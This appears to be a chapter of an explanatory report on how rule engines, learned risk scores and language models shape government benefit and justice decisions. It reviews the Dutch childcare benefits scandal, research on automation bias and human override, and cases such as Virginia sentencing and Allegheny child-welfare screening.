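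The same study compared 1,200 applications that the model had selected with 1,200 from other checks, and found no sign that staff had treated the model's cases more harshly. Staff telephoned the claimant or a third party in 140 of the model's cases and 83 of the others. Among childcare claimants who had not fully answered a request for information, staff sent reminders to 71 of 221 in the model's group and 14 of 197 in the comparison group. The comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable, and the study did not examine whether any decision was right. The study is decent evidence that staff gave the model's cases the agency's ordinary treatment, but that treatment was often harsh, and the model selected some groups for it far more often than others.

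The model played a smaller part in the wider scandal than is sometimes claimed. Tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Recanati (2024), in *Automated Decision-Making in Government and the Risk to Democratic Norms*, writes that an algorithm incorrectly accused more than 20,000 families, but the official records show that staff made every decision on the applications the model selected. The records also show that about 5,500 of the roughly 80,000 people it selected were recognised victims of the scandal. According to Amnesty International, 19,000 parents had already received compensation by mid-2021, so many victims must have come to the agency's attention in other ways.

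However, the scores were meant to find mistakes in benefit applications, and other teams came to use them as a general sign of suspicion. Staff used them when screening reports of suspected fraud, choosing addresses for joint inspections and deciding whether to investigate people named in connection with terrorist financing. For inspections and terrorist financing, they kept using late-2019 scores until mid-2020, after the monthly runs had stopped.

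### Tracing an error without a written rule

The ministry could not work out how much any single indicator had contributed to the scores, because the indicators strengthened or weakened one another and their weights had changed over the years. Most selected people also differed from the average on many indicators, so they would probably have stayed in the highest-risk group if one had been different. An investigator can look for people wrongly refused under an outdated income limit by searching for incomes just above it, but there is no similar search for people whom the model selected because of their nationality.

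Reviewers could not see inside the model, which Amnesty International calls a black box. But the data protection authority obtained eight scorecards listing the points for each indicator, so the agency could have shown reviewers which indicators had raised a score. That would not have fully explained how the model arrived at its weights.

Removing an objectionable indicator may not solve the problem either, because other indicators can act as stand-ins for it. The Dutch model also used the age of a person's citizen service number, which the agency's documentation described as a way to determine how long someone had been in the country. The median was 2 years among people selected for childcare checks, compared with 28 among all recipients. According to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the designers of a welfare fraud model in Amsterdam recognised that some of its 15 features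 could act as stand-ins for gender or racial background, even though none explicitly referred to either.

#### An estimate is not an entitlement

A rule that correctly reflects the law gives the right answer when the facts are right, but an accurate score can still be wrong about an individual claimant. If the office's scores are well calibrated, about 87 of every 100 claims that score 0.87 contain an error and 13 do not. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) lists among its sources of error that a probabilistic tool makes some mistakes even when everyone does everything perfectly.

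A model can also measure something other than what the law requires. Under Dutch law, a foreigner's right to childcare benefit depends on lawful residence. The data protection authority found no indicator for lawful residence in the model, only the citizenship indicator. A Swedish mother living lawfully in Utrecht could therefore meet the legal condition while her nationality raised her score. Her nationality could never get her selected on its own, but it could be the deciding factor when combined with a low income and no partner. Recanati describes a similar mismatch in Jordan, where a poverty programme treated high electricity use as a sign that a family was less poor, although poor families may use more electricity because their appliances are old.

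Landau and colleagues argue that software must never replace the criteria in the law. A person who challenges a decision should be able to present any evidence relevant to the legal test, including evidence the software did not use.

#### Past decisions become future scores

A learned model can reproduce mistakes that nobody wrote into it. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes how a British medical school in the 1980s built a program to sort applicants, using its past admissions decisions as examples. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the staff who made those decisions had done the same.

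The Dutch agency trained its model on applications that staff had already judged correct or incorrect, later including applications the model itself had selected. If the agency lost a contract that a parent had posted and a reviewer then cut the benefit, that file could enter the training data as an incorrect application and make similar parents look riskier. The agency also reviewed some randomly selected applications, which helps correct for the model's choice of cases but not for the lost contract, because the reviewer's label would still be wrong.

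#### The same claim can get a different score next month

Retraining changes a model's behaviour without anyone rewriting a rule. As the Dutch model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch citizenship, the citizenship indicator lost its predictive value. The agency removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019. Two parents in identical circumstances could get different scores a few months apart even if the law on childcare benefits had not changed.

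An agency that wants to explain an old decision therefore needs the old model. The Dutch agency had not documented any training before March 2016, and the ministry could not retrieve the 2014 indicator scores from the archive. Landau and colleagues recommend keeping each version, including the parameters fitted from data, so that the same inputs still produce the same output when someone challenges a decision. They also recommend retesting a system's arrangements for handling such challenges after any significant modification.

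### Adding a language model

The fictional office now adds a language model to the rules engine and the risk score. The model summarizes a 40-page file in half a page for the reviewer and, after she decides, drafts the letter to the claimant.

For the woman with the mistyped income, the summary might read: "The claimant works part-time in a bakery and earns 830 a week, which is above the limit. The file contains no evidence to the contrary." The second sentence is false, because her payslip for 380 is on page 31, but it reads as clearly and confidently as a true one. A language model writes by repeatedly adding a likely continuation of the text it has read and written so far. This process doesn't guarantee that every statement matches a document or that every important document is mentioned.

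Invented facts are easier to catch than missing ones. If the summary mentions a letter dated 3 May, the reviewer can look for it, and a page reference beside each statement makes this quick. But page references don't help with a payslip that the summary leaves out, because there is no statement to check. The reviewer will find the payslip only if she reads the file, and the office bought the software so that she wouldn't have to read all 40 pages. To measure omissions, the office could have staff read a sample of files in full and list the facts that matter before they see the summaries.

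Invented text can also contain convincing detail. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes a security guard in China who showed his poems to a chatbot. Over several months, the chatbot offered him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan and named a real place in his town where he could meet an agent. He prepared for the meeting, but it never took place. The case shows that a specific sum or address is weak evidence that a text is true. It is an extreme case involving a consumer chatbot, so it gives little indication of how often a summary of a benefits file would be wrong.

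A language model that drafts the reasons for a decision can also introduce plausible reasons that played no part in it. The rules engine refused the claim because 830 is more than 500, but the language model might add that the claimant "did not provide evidence of reduced hours". The claimant could then spend her appeal proving that her hours fell, when she only needed to point out a typing error. If the reviewer signs the draft unchanged, the record will attribute to the reviewer reasoning she never followed. A safer design would copy the figures and the legal rule from the rules engine and use the language model only to make the wording clearer.

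If the office rents its language model, it may not control when the model changes. The supplier can release an update that makes summaries shorter, and they may start to leave out employers' letters. The model can also summarise the same file differently each time, because many systems choose their words partly at random. Running a file again may therefore not reproduce the summary the reviewer saw, so the office should save that summary, along with the model version and the instructions the model received.

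Software shapes the decision before the reviewer makes it, because the score determines which claims she sees and the summary determines which facts she sees first. Ji argues more broadly that the authority of AI systems often begins before any final decision, when need is turned into a predicted cost or risk into a probability. A record of only the recommendation and her response would miss most of this influence.

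| | Rule-based software | Learned score | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Result of a written condition | Estimate based on past cases | Summary or draft text |
| What a reviewer can check | The facts and the rule | The facts, but not the score itself | Each statement against the file |
| Typical error | Wrong figure or outdated rule | Biased examples or a poor substitute for the legal test | Missing or invented fact |
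| How to find it | Trace the rule and rerun the claim | Review random claims, including unflagged ones | Read the whole file |
| Why behaviour changes | Someone edits a rule | Engineers retrain the model | Supplier update, new instructions or chance |

### Old problems and new uses

AI doesn't remove the problems the office already had. The income figure of 830 is still wrong, and it may now look more convincing. The rules engine uses it, the risk model may use it too, and the summary repeats it. A reviewer who sees the same figure in three places could easily take this as confirmation, although all three come from one typing mistake.

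AI also does not give staff powers they lack. An Australian aged care assessor with an excellent AI summary still could not change the funding level. Workload remains a constraint too. The Dutch agency stopped running its model in November 2019 because it needed the reviewers to handle a growing backlog of objections and complaints. Reviewers can also still be blamed for the decisions. Dutch officials formally made every decision, just as the fictional reviewer signs every letter, but neither had much influence over what they were given to review.

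AI can also do things that a rules engine can't, most obviously read free text. In aged care, a language model could find an assessor's note about a wife's coming surgery and flag it for someone with the power to act on it. In the benefits office, it could compare the typed income with the scanned payslip before the rules engine runs. If one figure was 830 and the other 380, it could report the mismatch, and the clerk could confirm the mistake in seconds.

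Risk scores could also do more good if agencies used them to offer help. The Dutch agency included citizenship partly because staff had noticed that people without Dutch nationality sometimes struggled with the application. The agency responded by selecting more of them for checks that delayed their money. It also expanded its online help, including in other languages, and the Ministerie van Financiën thinks this may be one reason citizenship lost predictive value. If so, the help prevented some of the errors that the model was built to find.

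The payslip comparison is probably the safest of these uses. After a false alarm, the clerk only has to take a quick look, and a missed mistake leaves the claim no worse off than before. This is true only as long as staff keep checking payslips themselves. If the office tells them to open a payslip only when the software raises an alarm, nobody will catch the mistakes it misses.

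## Why people accept wrong outputs

When software compares typed figures with payslips, staff may stop opening the payslips themselves, even if nobody tells them to stop. Psychologists studied this habit in simulated cockpits long before government offices had AI. They divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, in which the person misses a problem that the system did not flag, and errors of commission, in which the person follows the system's wrong advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it.

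In the fictional benefits office, a reviewer makes an error of commission if they approve the mistaken refusal even though the payslip for 380 is open beside it. A clerk who would once have noticed the swapped digits makes an error of omission if they now miss them because they are waiting for an alert that never comes.

### How checking stops

Automation bias often starts with a reasonable use of attention. A reviewer who found the income figure right in the last 200 claims has little reason to check the payslip for the next one, and she has other work to do. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, concludes that people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. High accuracy seems to make this worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found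 that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An agency that improves its software may therefore have fewer wrong outputs but catch a smaller share of them.

The output can also become an anchor, a starting point that pulls later judgements towards it. A reviewer who sees "refuse" before she opens the file may read an employer's letter as a weak excuse, even though it would have convinced her if she had read it first. She has looked at the evidence but given it too little weight. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes this from never looking at the evidence. Putting a payslip on the screen helps a reviewer who would not have searched for it, but may do little for one who discounts it.

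People may not know afterwards which of these they did. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots in airline-type cockpits sometimes "remembered" seeing expected signals that had not been there. Similarly, a reviewer could sincerely believe she checked the payslip when she had not.

Disagreeing with the software usually takes more work than agreeing. A reviewer may be able to accept a refusal with one click, whereas an override may require a new figure, a written reason and a supervisor's approval. She may also think overriding is riskier, because she can blame the software if she accepts a wrong refusal but is solely responsible if she overrides a correct one.

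The evidence for this personal risk is mostly indirect. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action, and accepting an output can feel like inaction. Being answerable might also make people more careful, but when Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance, it had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

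### The flight simulator experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a task with a non-AI computer aid with people who did it unaided. Skitka's report to NASA gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment, with 80 students in two groups.

Each student used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map, the student had to press the correct button. There were 100 such events over eight trials, which took a little over an hour in total. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

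The aid was right on 88 events, stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Each group's figures are average numbers of correct responses. The unaided group's figure for the six wrong instructions follows by subtraction from its other averages.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong (6) | 2.1 | about 6 |
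| All events (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it did not flag, while students without it missed 3 per cent. (Skitka's discussion implies 35 per cent, which does not fit the averages.) Students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They could have avoided all of these errors by looking at another part of the same screen.

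The students thought the aid was right about 82 per cent of the time, when it was right about 94 per cent of the time, so blind faith in it does not explain their errors. Those who made more errors were more likely to believe that the aid improved their accuracy and had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map. The students answered these questions after the task, so their beliefs may partly be a result of how they had worked.

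Across all 100 events, people with the aid did better than those without it. The published abstract's statement that the unaided group did better is true of the events on which the aid failed. Users gained about 11 correct responses from the aid and lost about six, so a system can be useful even when it causes automation bias. Whether the gain is worthwhile depends on how serious the new errors are, and a missed alarm in a cockpit can do far more harm than 11 slow button presses.

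In a second experiment in Skitka's report, some students had a partner who also had to watch the display between multiplication problems. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. Explaining the two kinds of error to students beforehand reduced the wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but had no effect on omissions. Someone who has been warned can question a wrong instruction, but has nothing to prompt a check when the system gives no alert.

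An AI that withholds its prediction may mislead professionals too. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested healthcare staff with an AI that does this when it is unsure. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, in which staff miss a condition that a person has.

### Three Dutch experiments with a teacher's score

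*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) describes a study in which people in the Netherlands acted as members of a school board. Three teachers had finished a trial year, and the board could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance.

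The teacher with the lowest score, 4, was never the one with the worst written evaluation. Half the participants read that a machine learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half that human consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95 per cent accurate. The table shows how many participants followed the score by letting the lowest-scoring teacher go.

| Experiment | Participants | Algorithm's score | Consultants' score |
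|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

In all three experiments, most people sided with the written evaluation. Citizens followed the algorithm and the consultants at slightly different rates, but these differences could easily be chance. Civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants, the opposite of what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had predicted.

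Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's result is good evidence that the word "algorithm" does not make people abandon their judgement, but weaker evidence against the kind of automation bias measured in the flight experiment. They looked for more deference to an algorithm than to a human expert, so a person who deferred too much to both would not count. They also put the conflicting evidence in the same small table as the score, so participants did not have to search for it. The task also had no right answer, and if the scores were 95 per cent accurate, someone who followed them may have made the better decision.

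#### Does the teacher's name matter?

The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or prior belief. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname for the teacher with the lowest score, while others saw El Amrani, a common name among Dutch people with a Moroccan background. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc limited this analysis to participants of Dutch descent. The percentages are again the share of participants who let the lowest-scoring teacher go.

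| Participants and source of score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Among citizens, 12.3 per cent followed the low score when the teacher had a Moroccan surname and 8.6 per cent when she had a Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that selective adherence occurs with both human and algorithmic advice. However, the result is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction (p = 0.042, or 0.083 with a two-sided test). Most of the gap also came from people who thought consultants had produced the scores, and the gap was only one percentage point with the algorithm. The experiment was too small to show that the two sources differ, but it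 gives little direct support for selective adherence to algorithms.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite American experiments by Green and Chen in which members of the public judged how likely defendants were to reoffend. Participants relied more on a computer's risk score when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

The civil servants did the reverse, and were less likely to let the teacher with the Moroccan surname go. They took part weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, and a third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made them more alert to discrimination and to the dangers of algorithms. In support, they report that among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, the rates of following the algorithm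 (6.9 per cent) and the consultants (8.8 per cent) no longer differed significantly.

But that comparison concerns distrust of algorithms and doesn't explain why the surname had the opposite effect. The civil servants may also have wanted to look unprejudiced, especially as the invitation came from a panel with links to the government. Their professional training may have played a part, although Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt it because other studies have found discrimination among trained officials. The task also differed slightly, because every civil servant saw a version in which the teacher with the lowest score had the best written evaluation, which made the score easier to reject. The third experiment doesn't show whether attitudes had changed lastingly or people were only cautious for a few weeks.

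### When a correction takes work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of effort directly. They paid 2,784 people recruited online to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions in tables from company reports. Above each table was a figure, supposedly from an AI but in fact chosen by the researchers, and the participant had to say whether it was correct. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong.

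In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the others also had to type the right one. The second group objected less often and missed more errors, as the theory predicts. But they also rejected fewer correct figures and were slightly more accurate overall (68 per cent compared with 66 per cent). After adjusting for age, attitudes and other differences, Beck and colleagues found no effect on accuracy. Their abstract emphasises the missed errors and omits the offsetting gain. The extra work seems to have discouraged both justified and unjustified objections.

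Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about AI and automation a week earlier, those with more favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate. Offering a 75 pence bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. It also made no difference whether the first three AI figures were all right or all wrong, so an early impression of the system did not carry over into later answers.

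Participants caught 82 per cent of mistyped figures, such as those with swapped digits, but only 31 per cent of errors that broke a rule for what counts as a company's emissions. The rules were at the bottom of every screen. On these results, reviewers are likely to catch the swapped digits in 830 if the payslip is in front of them, but they would probably struggle more with a figure that was copied correctly but should not count as income under the law. People may miss such errors because they lack knowledge rather than because they trust the software. The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so its results cannot separate the two causes.

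### Chatbot advice to caseworkers

Language models add advice written in fluent sentences. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested the effect of such advice on 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but don't decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the food assistance programme SNAP, such as whether a client may deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53 to 100 per cent.

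The caseworkers without chatbot suggestions got 49 per cent of the questions right, while those with suggestions averaged about 70 per cent. To measure the harm from wrong advice, Gosciak and colleagues compared answers on 35 questions for which some participants had seen an incorrect suggestion.

| Questions | Wrong suggestion | No suggestion | Correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 75% | 85% |
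| Medium | 22% | 54% | 79% |
| Hard | 13% | 22% | 68% |

Three quarters of the control group's answers to the easy questions were right, so many of the caseworkers who followed a wrong suggestion on those questions must have been able to answer correctly without it. This looks like a true error of commission, although there were only four easy questions. On the hard questions, following the chatbot was reasonable for caseworkers who did not know the answer, particularly as the researchers had asked participants not to look anything up.

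The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They said they followed about 70 per cent of its suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not change significantly with its quality. This led them to accept wrong advice and also to reject good advice. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still answered only 65 per cent correctly.

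### From the laboratory to the office

None of these participants made decisions that could wrongly stop someone's benefits. Skitka's students took part for course credit, and the people checking emissions tables earned £1.95. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that such conditions exaggerate automation bias. Among the studies it reviewed, five that found the bias had recruited people through Amazon's market for small online jobs, where workers earn more by finishing quickly. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks that resembled their own work. Three others with experts and realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it.

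Kahn and colleagues also found fewer errors among people with relevant training. They asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify aircraft, then showed them advice and let them change their answers. When an AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it an estimated 8 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for members of the public of similar age and education. Training may not fully explain the difference, because the public did the task in 2022, three years before the cadets, and people were not randomly assigned to military training.

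However, expertise does not reliably protect people from accepting wrong outputs. The 2010 review found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that practice alone does not overcome it. These findings are compatible if experts do well when they have time to concentrate but lose much of their advantage when they have to handle several tasks at once. A benefits officer with a full caseload is probably closer to the second situation than an expert who has set aside an hour for an experiment.

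The time pressure in the experiments also differed from that in an office. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft, while the caseworkers in Los Angeles could take as long as they liked and typically spent under 40 seconds on a question. A benefits officer may have several minutes for a claim, but she may also have a 40-page file to read while other claims build up.

Errors were far more common in some experiments than in a decent working system. In the emissions experiment, more than half the figures that counted were wrong, which gives people good reason to stay suspicious. A reviewer whose software is right 98% of the time could work for a day without seeing an error. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that deference could grow as officials gain experience with reliable systems, but an experiment lasting a few minutes cannot show this.

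Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week trial in Los Angeles in which caseworkers' use of a chatbot tended to decline over time. A recommendation that arrives with every claim is harder to ignore than a chatbot that staff must choose to open.

Laboratory experiments may overstate automation bias because participants have little at stake, and understate it because errors are frequent and sessions are short. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which cites the emissions experiment, says that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary by task, interface and accountability. The experiments show that capable people sometimes accept outputs they could have recognised as wrong, but an agency can't use the rate from a flight simulator study to estimate how often its own staff do so. Field studies of judges and caseworkers are closer to an agency's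 working conditions, but they have their own difficulties.

### Software that "only applies the law"

Most of the experiments presented their advice as a prediction or an AI's answer. Rule-based software can be more persuasive because it is presented as only applying the law. A caseworker who doubts its output may feel that she is questioning the statute, rather than a forecast such as a risk score, and that she needs a legal argument to do so.

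de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied a system of this kind. A Dutch city uses a rules engine called Avola to help caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Legal experts validate the coded rules, and the caseworkers make the final decision. The city describes Avola in its public register of algorithms, where it labels the system high risk and lists the legal articles that the software implements.

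These are good reasons to trust the rules, but not the figures that staff type in. Saying that the software "only applies the law" can also hide a choice. The official who manages Avola sees it as a way to carry out municipal policy, and a city's policy may settle questions that the legislation leaves open. A caseworker who takes the output for the law itself might not realise there was anything to decide.

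de Troya and colleagues asked eight people from the city's staff, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups to map how Avola works and who oversees it. The exercise identified hazards that the register alone would not have revealed, including wrongful denials of benefits and people's inability to contest them. The city employees in the study managed Avola or oversaw algorithms, and none was a frontline caseworker. The register says that caseworkers have discretion over the final decision, but that is no evidence of how often they use it.

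People may also defer less to a rules engine than to a learned model, because a caseworker who knows the law can compare a rule with the Act but can't check a learned score that way. In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's study, citizens treated scores from an algorithm and from consultants much alike, so a score's label may influence people less than one would expect. The behaviour of Australia's aged care assessors can't show how much people defer, because the law requires them to accept the funding level whether or not they trust it.

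In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could give caseworkers the same mistaken refusal, with the payslip one click away, and tell half of them that the software had applied the legal rules and the other half that it had made a prediction from past cases. If the first group opened the payslip less often, the way the software was described would be part of the reason caseworkers accept wrong outputs.

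## When and how people override the system

A caseworker who opens the payslip and sees 380 still needs a way to act on that figure. One office might let her stop the refusal letter but not grant the claim. Another might let her grant it, or correct the income before the software applies the rule. The term "human in the loop" could accurately describe all of these arrangements.

### What the reviewer has the power to change

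Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, distinguish such arrangements using oracle machines, a concept from computability theory. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, send a query to an outside source and continue with the answer. Chiodo and colleagues treat a person as the outside source and don't assume that the person's answers are correct.

The count includes only real questions, meaning those whose answer can change which results are still possible. If the software sends the same refusal whichever box a reviewer ticks, the question isn't real. Being able to press an emergency stop doesn't make a question real either, because stopping ends the process without a result.

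In trivial monitoring, the program makes no real queries. The person can halt it, but any output depends on the machine alone. In endpoint action, the program makes one real query, at the end, and the answer becomes the output. This corresponds to a many-one reduction in mathematics, in which the machine turns the whole problem into a single question for the outside source. In involved interaction, the program makes several real queries, possibly without a fixed limit, and can use each answer to decide what to do next. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

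Chiodo and colleagues illustrate the designs with a route planner. The table adds the fictional benefits office and its mistyped income.

| Design | Route planner | Benefits office | What happens to the 830 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Driver accepts or rejects one route | Reviewer releases or holds the refusal | She can stop the letter but not grant the claim |
| Endpoint action | Driver picks one of several routes | Reviewer chooses "grant" or "refuse" | She can grant the claim, but the wrong income may stay on file |
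| Involved interaction | Driver settles times, stops and priorities along the way | Reviewer answers questions about the evidence before the rule runs | She can correct the income, and the rule then gives the right result |

Each design has weak points. Someone who only monitors has little to do, and may get tired or lack the courage to stop the process. Endpoint action depends entirely on what the person sees at one moment. Involved interaction gives the person the most influence, and Chiodo and colleagues prefer it. But a long exchange can tire people and makes it harder to establish afterwards whose input caused a bad result.

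Twenty yes-or-no questions can be mathematically equivalent to one choice from a list of about a million options, but a list that long is unusable in practice. Even with many questions to answer, people may not have the power to correct a mistake, as Australia's aged care assessors have found.

People also need enough time to override a system. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the human operator could brake and steer, but the system first warned her 0.2 seconds before the impact, which was too late for her to do either.

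### Judges who ignored the box

Virginia's judges had far more power and time than that. In July 2002 the state introduced a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent drug, theft and fraud offences whom the sentencing guidelines would otherwise send to jail or prison. Officials designed the points checklist behind the score to identify the quarter of these offenders least likely to commit another felony. For anyone below the cutoff, the sentencing papers had a ticked box on the front recommending an alternative punishment, such as probation. The judge could ignore the recommendation.

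*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants who scored just above the cutoff with those just below it. The two groups were very similar except for the ticked box that showed the recommendation. Defendants without it were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 per cent longer. The recommendation influenced judges, but they followed it in only 44 per cent of the cases where it appeared.

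Stevenson and Doleac tested whether judges overrode the system because they had better information about who was dangerous. They built their own prediction of reoffending from the court records and found that it did not explain the overrides. The defendant's age explained more. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare defendants under 23 from the usual jail or prison term than older defendants with the same score and guideline sentence.

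The checklist treated youth as a sign of higher risk. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more previous spells in jail or prison added only nine. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy, because young people are less mature and many stop offending as they grow up. The judges probably accepted the score as a measure of risk, but they were also deciding how much punishment a young person deserved, which the score did not measure.

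Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending, and it did not reduce incarceration among the nonviolent offenders it covered. Its influence seemed to fade over the years. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that following the tool strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people. Prosecutors may have been responsible for some of the overrides, because they often agreed a sentence with the defence before the judge saw the case.

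Other courts show a similar pattern. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (March 2026), reviewing the evidence in *Man and Machine*, conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They found that judges often override the tools and saw no sign of over-reliance. The strongest study they cite is a randomised trial with a sample of 1,891, in which only some decisions came with a risk assessment. Judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70 per cent of the time, and their error rates were no different from those of judges without it.

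That 70 per cent includes cases in which the judge would have made the same decision anyway, so it overstates the tool's influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also selected studies for their review through targeted rather than exhaustive searches, and nearly all of the evidence is from the United States. Most of the tools are fairly simple statistical checklists, so judges might respond differently to a language model that produces well-written legal arguments for its recommendation.

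### Call screeners who were shown the wrong score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether staff notice wrong scores in real cases. Since August 2016, call screeners on the county's child welfare hotline have used a learned model to help decide which reports to investigate. The model gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based on records such as earlier contact with child welfare services. It labels some of the highest-risk reports "mandatory", which means a screener needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

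After the launch, the county discovered that the software had been miscalculating some inputs, often by returning zero for information that was in the records. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with screeners' decisions on 11,802 reports up to December 2017.

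The screeners investigated 66 per cent of all reports labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory only because of the fault. They were even better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. When a report should have had the mandatory label, they were about as likely to investigate it if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as if the score was right.

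The screeners seem to have used the model's score while still forming their own view of each case. They investigated 58 per cent of the reports that would have qualified for the mandatory label before the model's launch, and 71 per cent afterwards.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners heard the calls themselves and could still open the original records, where the missing information was correct. The records gave screeners a way to check the score, as a payslip does for a benefits reviewer. The screeners had also learned to judge such reports before the county had a model, and the screen did not list the factors behind the score. A list might have exposed the fault, but screeners might also have taken it as a reason not to look at the records.

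The study compares each displayed score with the score the model should have produced, which can itself be wrong about a child. But the screeners' choices have some independent support. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. The screeners were less successful with exaggerated scores. They investigated more than half of the reports wrongly labelled mandatory, and below the highest scores they did not clearly distinguish exaggerated scores from correct ones.

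### What practitioners say they do

*From satisficing to artificing* (Snow, 2021) reports interviews with 13 practitioners in children's services about three tools, one in the United States and two in Britain. Nine described combining the tool with their own judgement, five described ignoring it, and only one deferred to it. Some people were in more than one group.

The practitioner used a rule-based tool that raised flags about a child. She first said that even five flags would not determine what she did. When Snow then described a child with five flags whom the practitioner had met and had no concerns about, the practitioner said she would investigate immediately. Snow thinks she may have answered out of caution rather than faith in the tool, since failing to protect a child is worse than making an unnecessary visit.

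Her two answers also show the weakness of asking people how they use software. Few professionals would say they approve whatever a tool recommends, and they may not realise when it has swayed them. Five of the 13 were not yet using the tool, so their answers were hypothetical. The study is more useful for its explanations of why people reject a tool than for its estimate of how many defer to one.

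### When overriding makes things worse

Those who ignored the tools often knew little about them. Some assumed that an AI tool could not take account of what social workers see on home visits, although both AI tools used case notes. One practitioner objected that the tool might not be "100% accurate every time", but no human colleague could meet that standard either. Another had gone to a school to discuss a child the tool rated as high risk and learned that the child had died.

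Snow cites earlier experiments in which people abandoned an algorithm more readily than a human who made the same mistake, but were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust it slightly. Snow saw something similar with the rule-based tool, whose data was often out of date. One practitioner stopped relying on the tool after complaining about the data without result. A colleague who joined a project to improve the data kept using the tool and found ways around the delays.

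Such rejections are algorithm aversion only if the tool would have answered the practitioner's question better than the practitioner did. Snow had no information about what later happened to the children, so the interviews can't show whether it would have. The Virginia judges who spared young defendants are not a clear example of algorithm aversion either, because they were pursuing a different goal.

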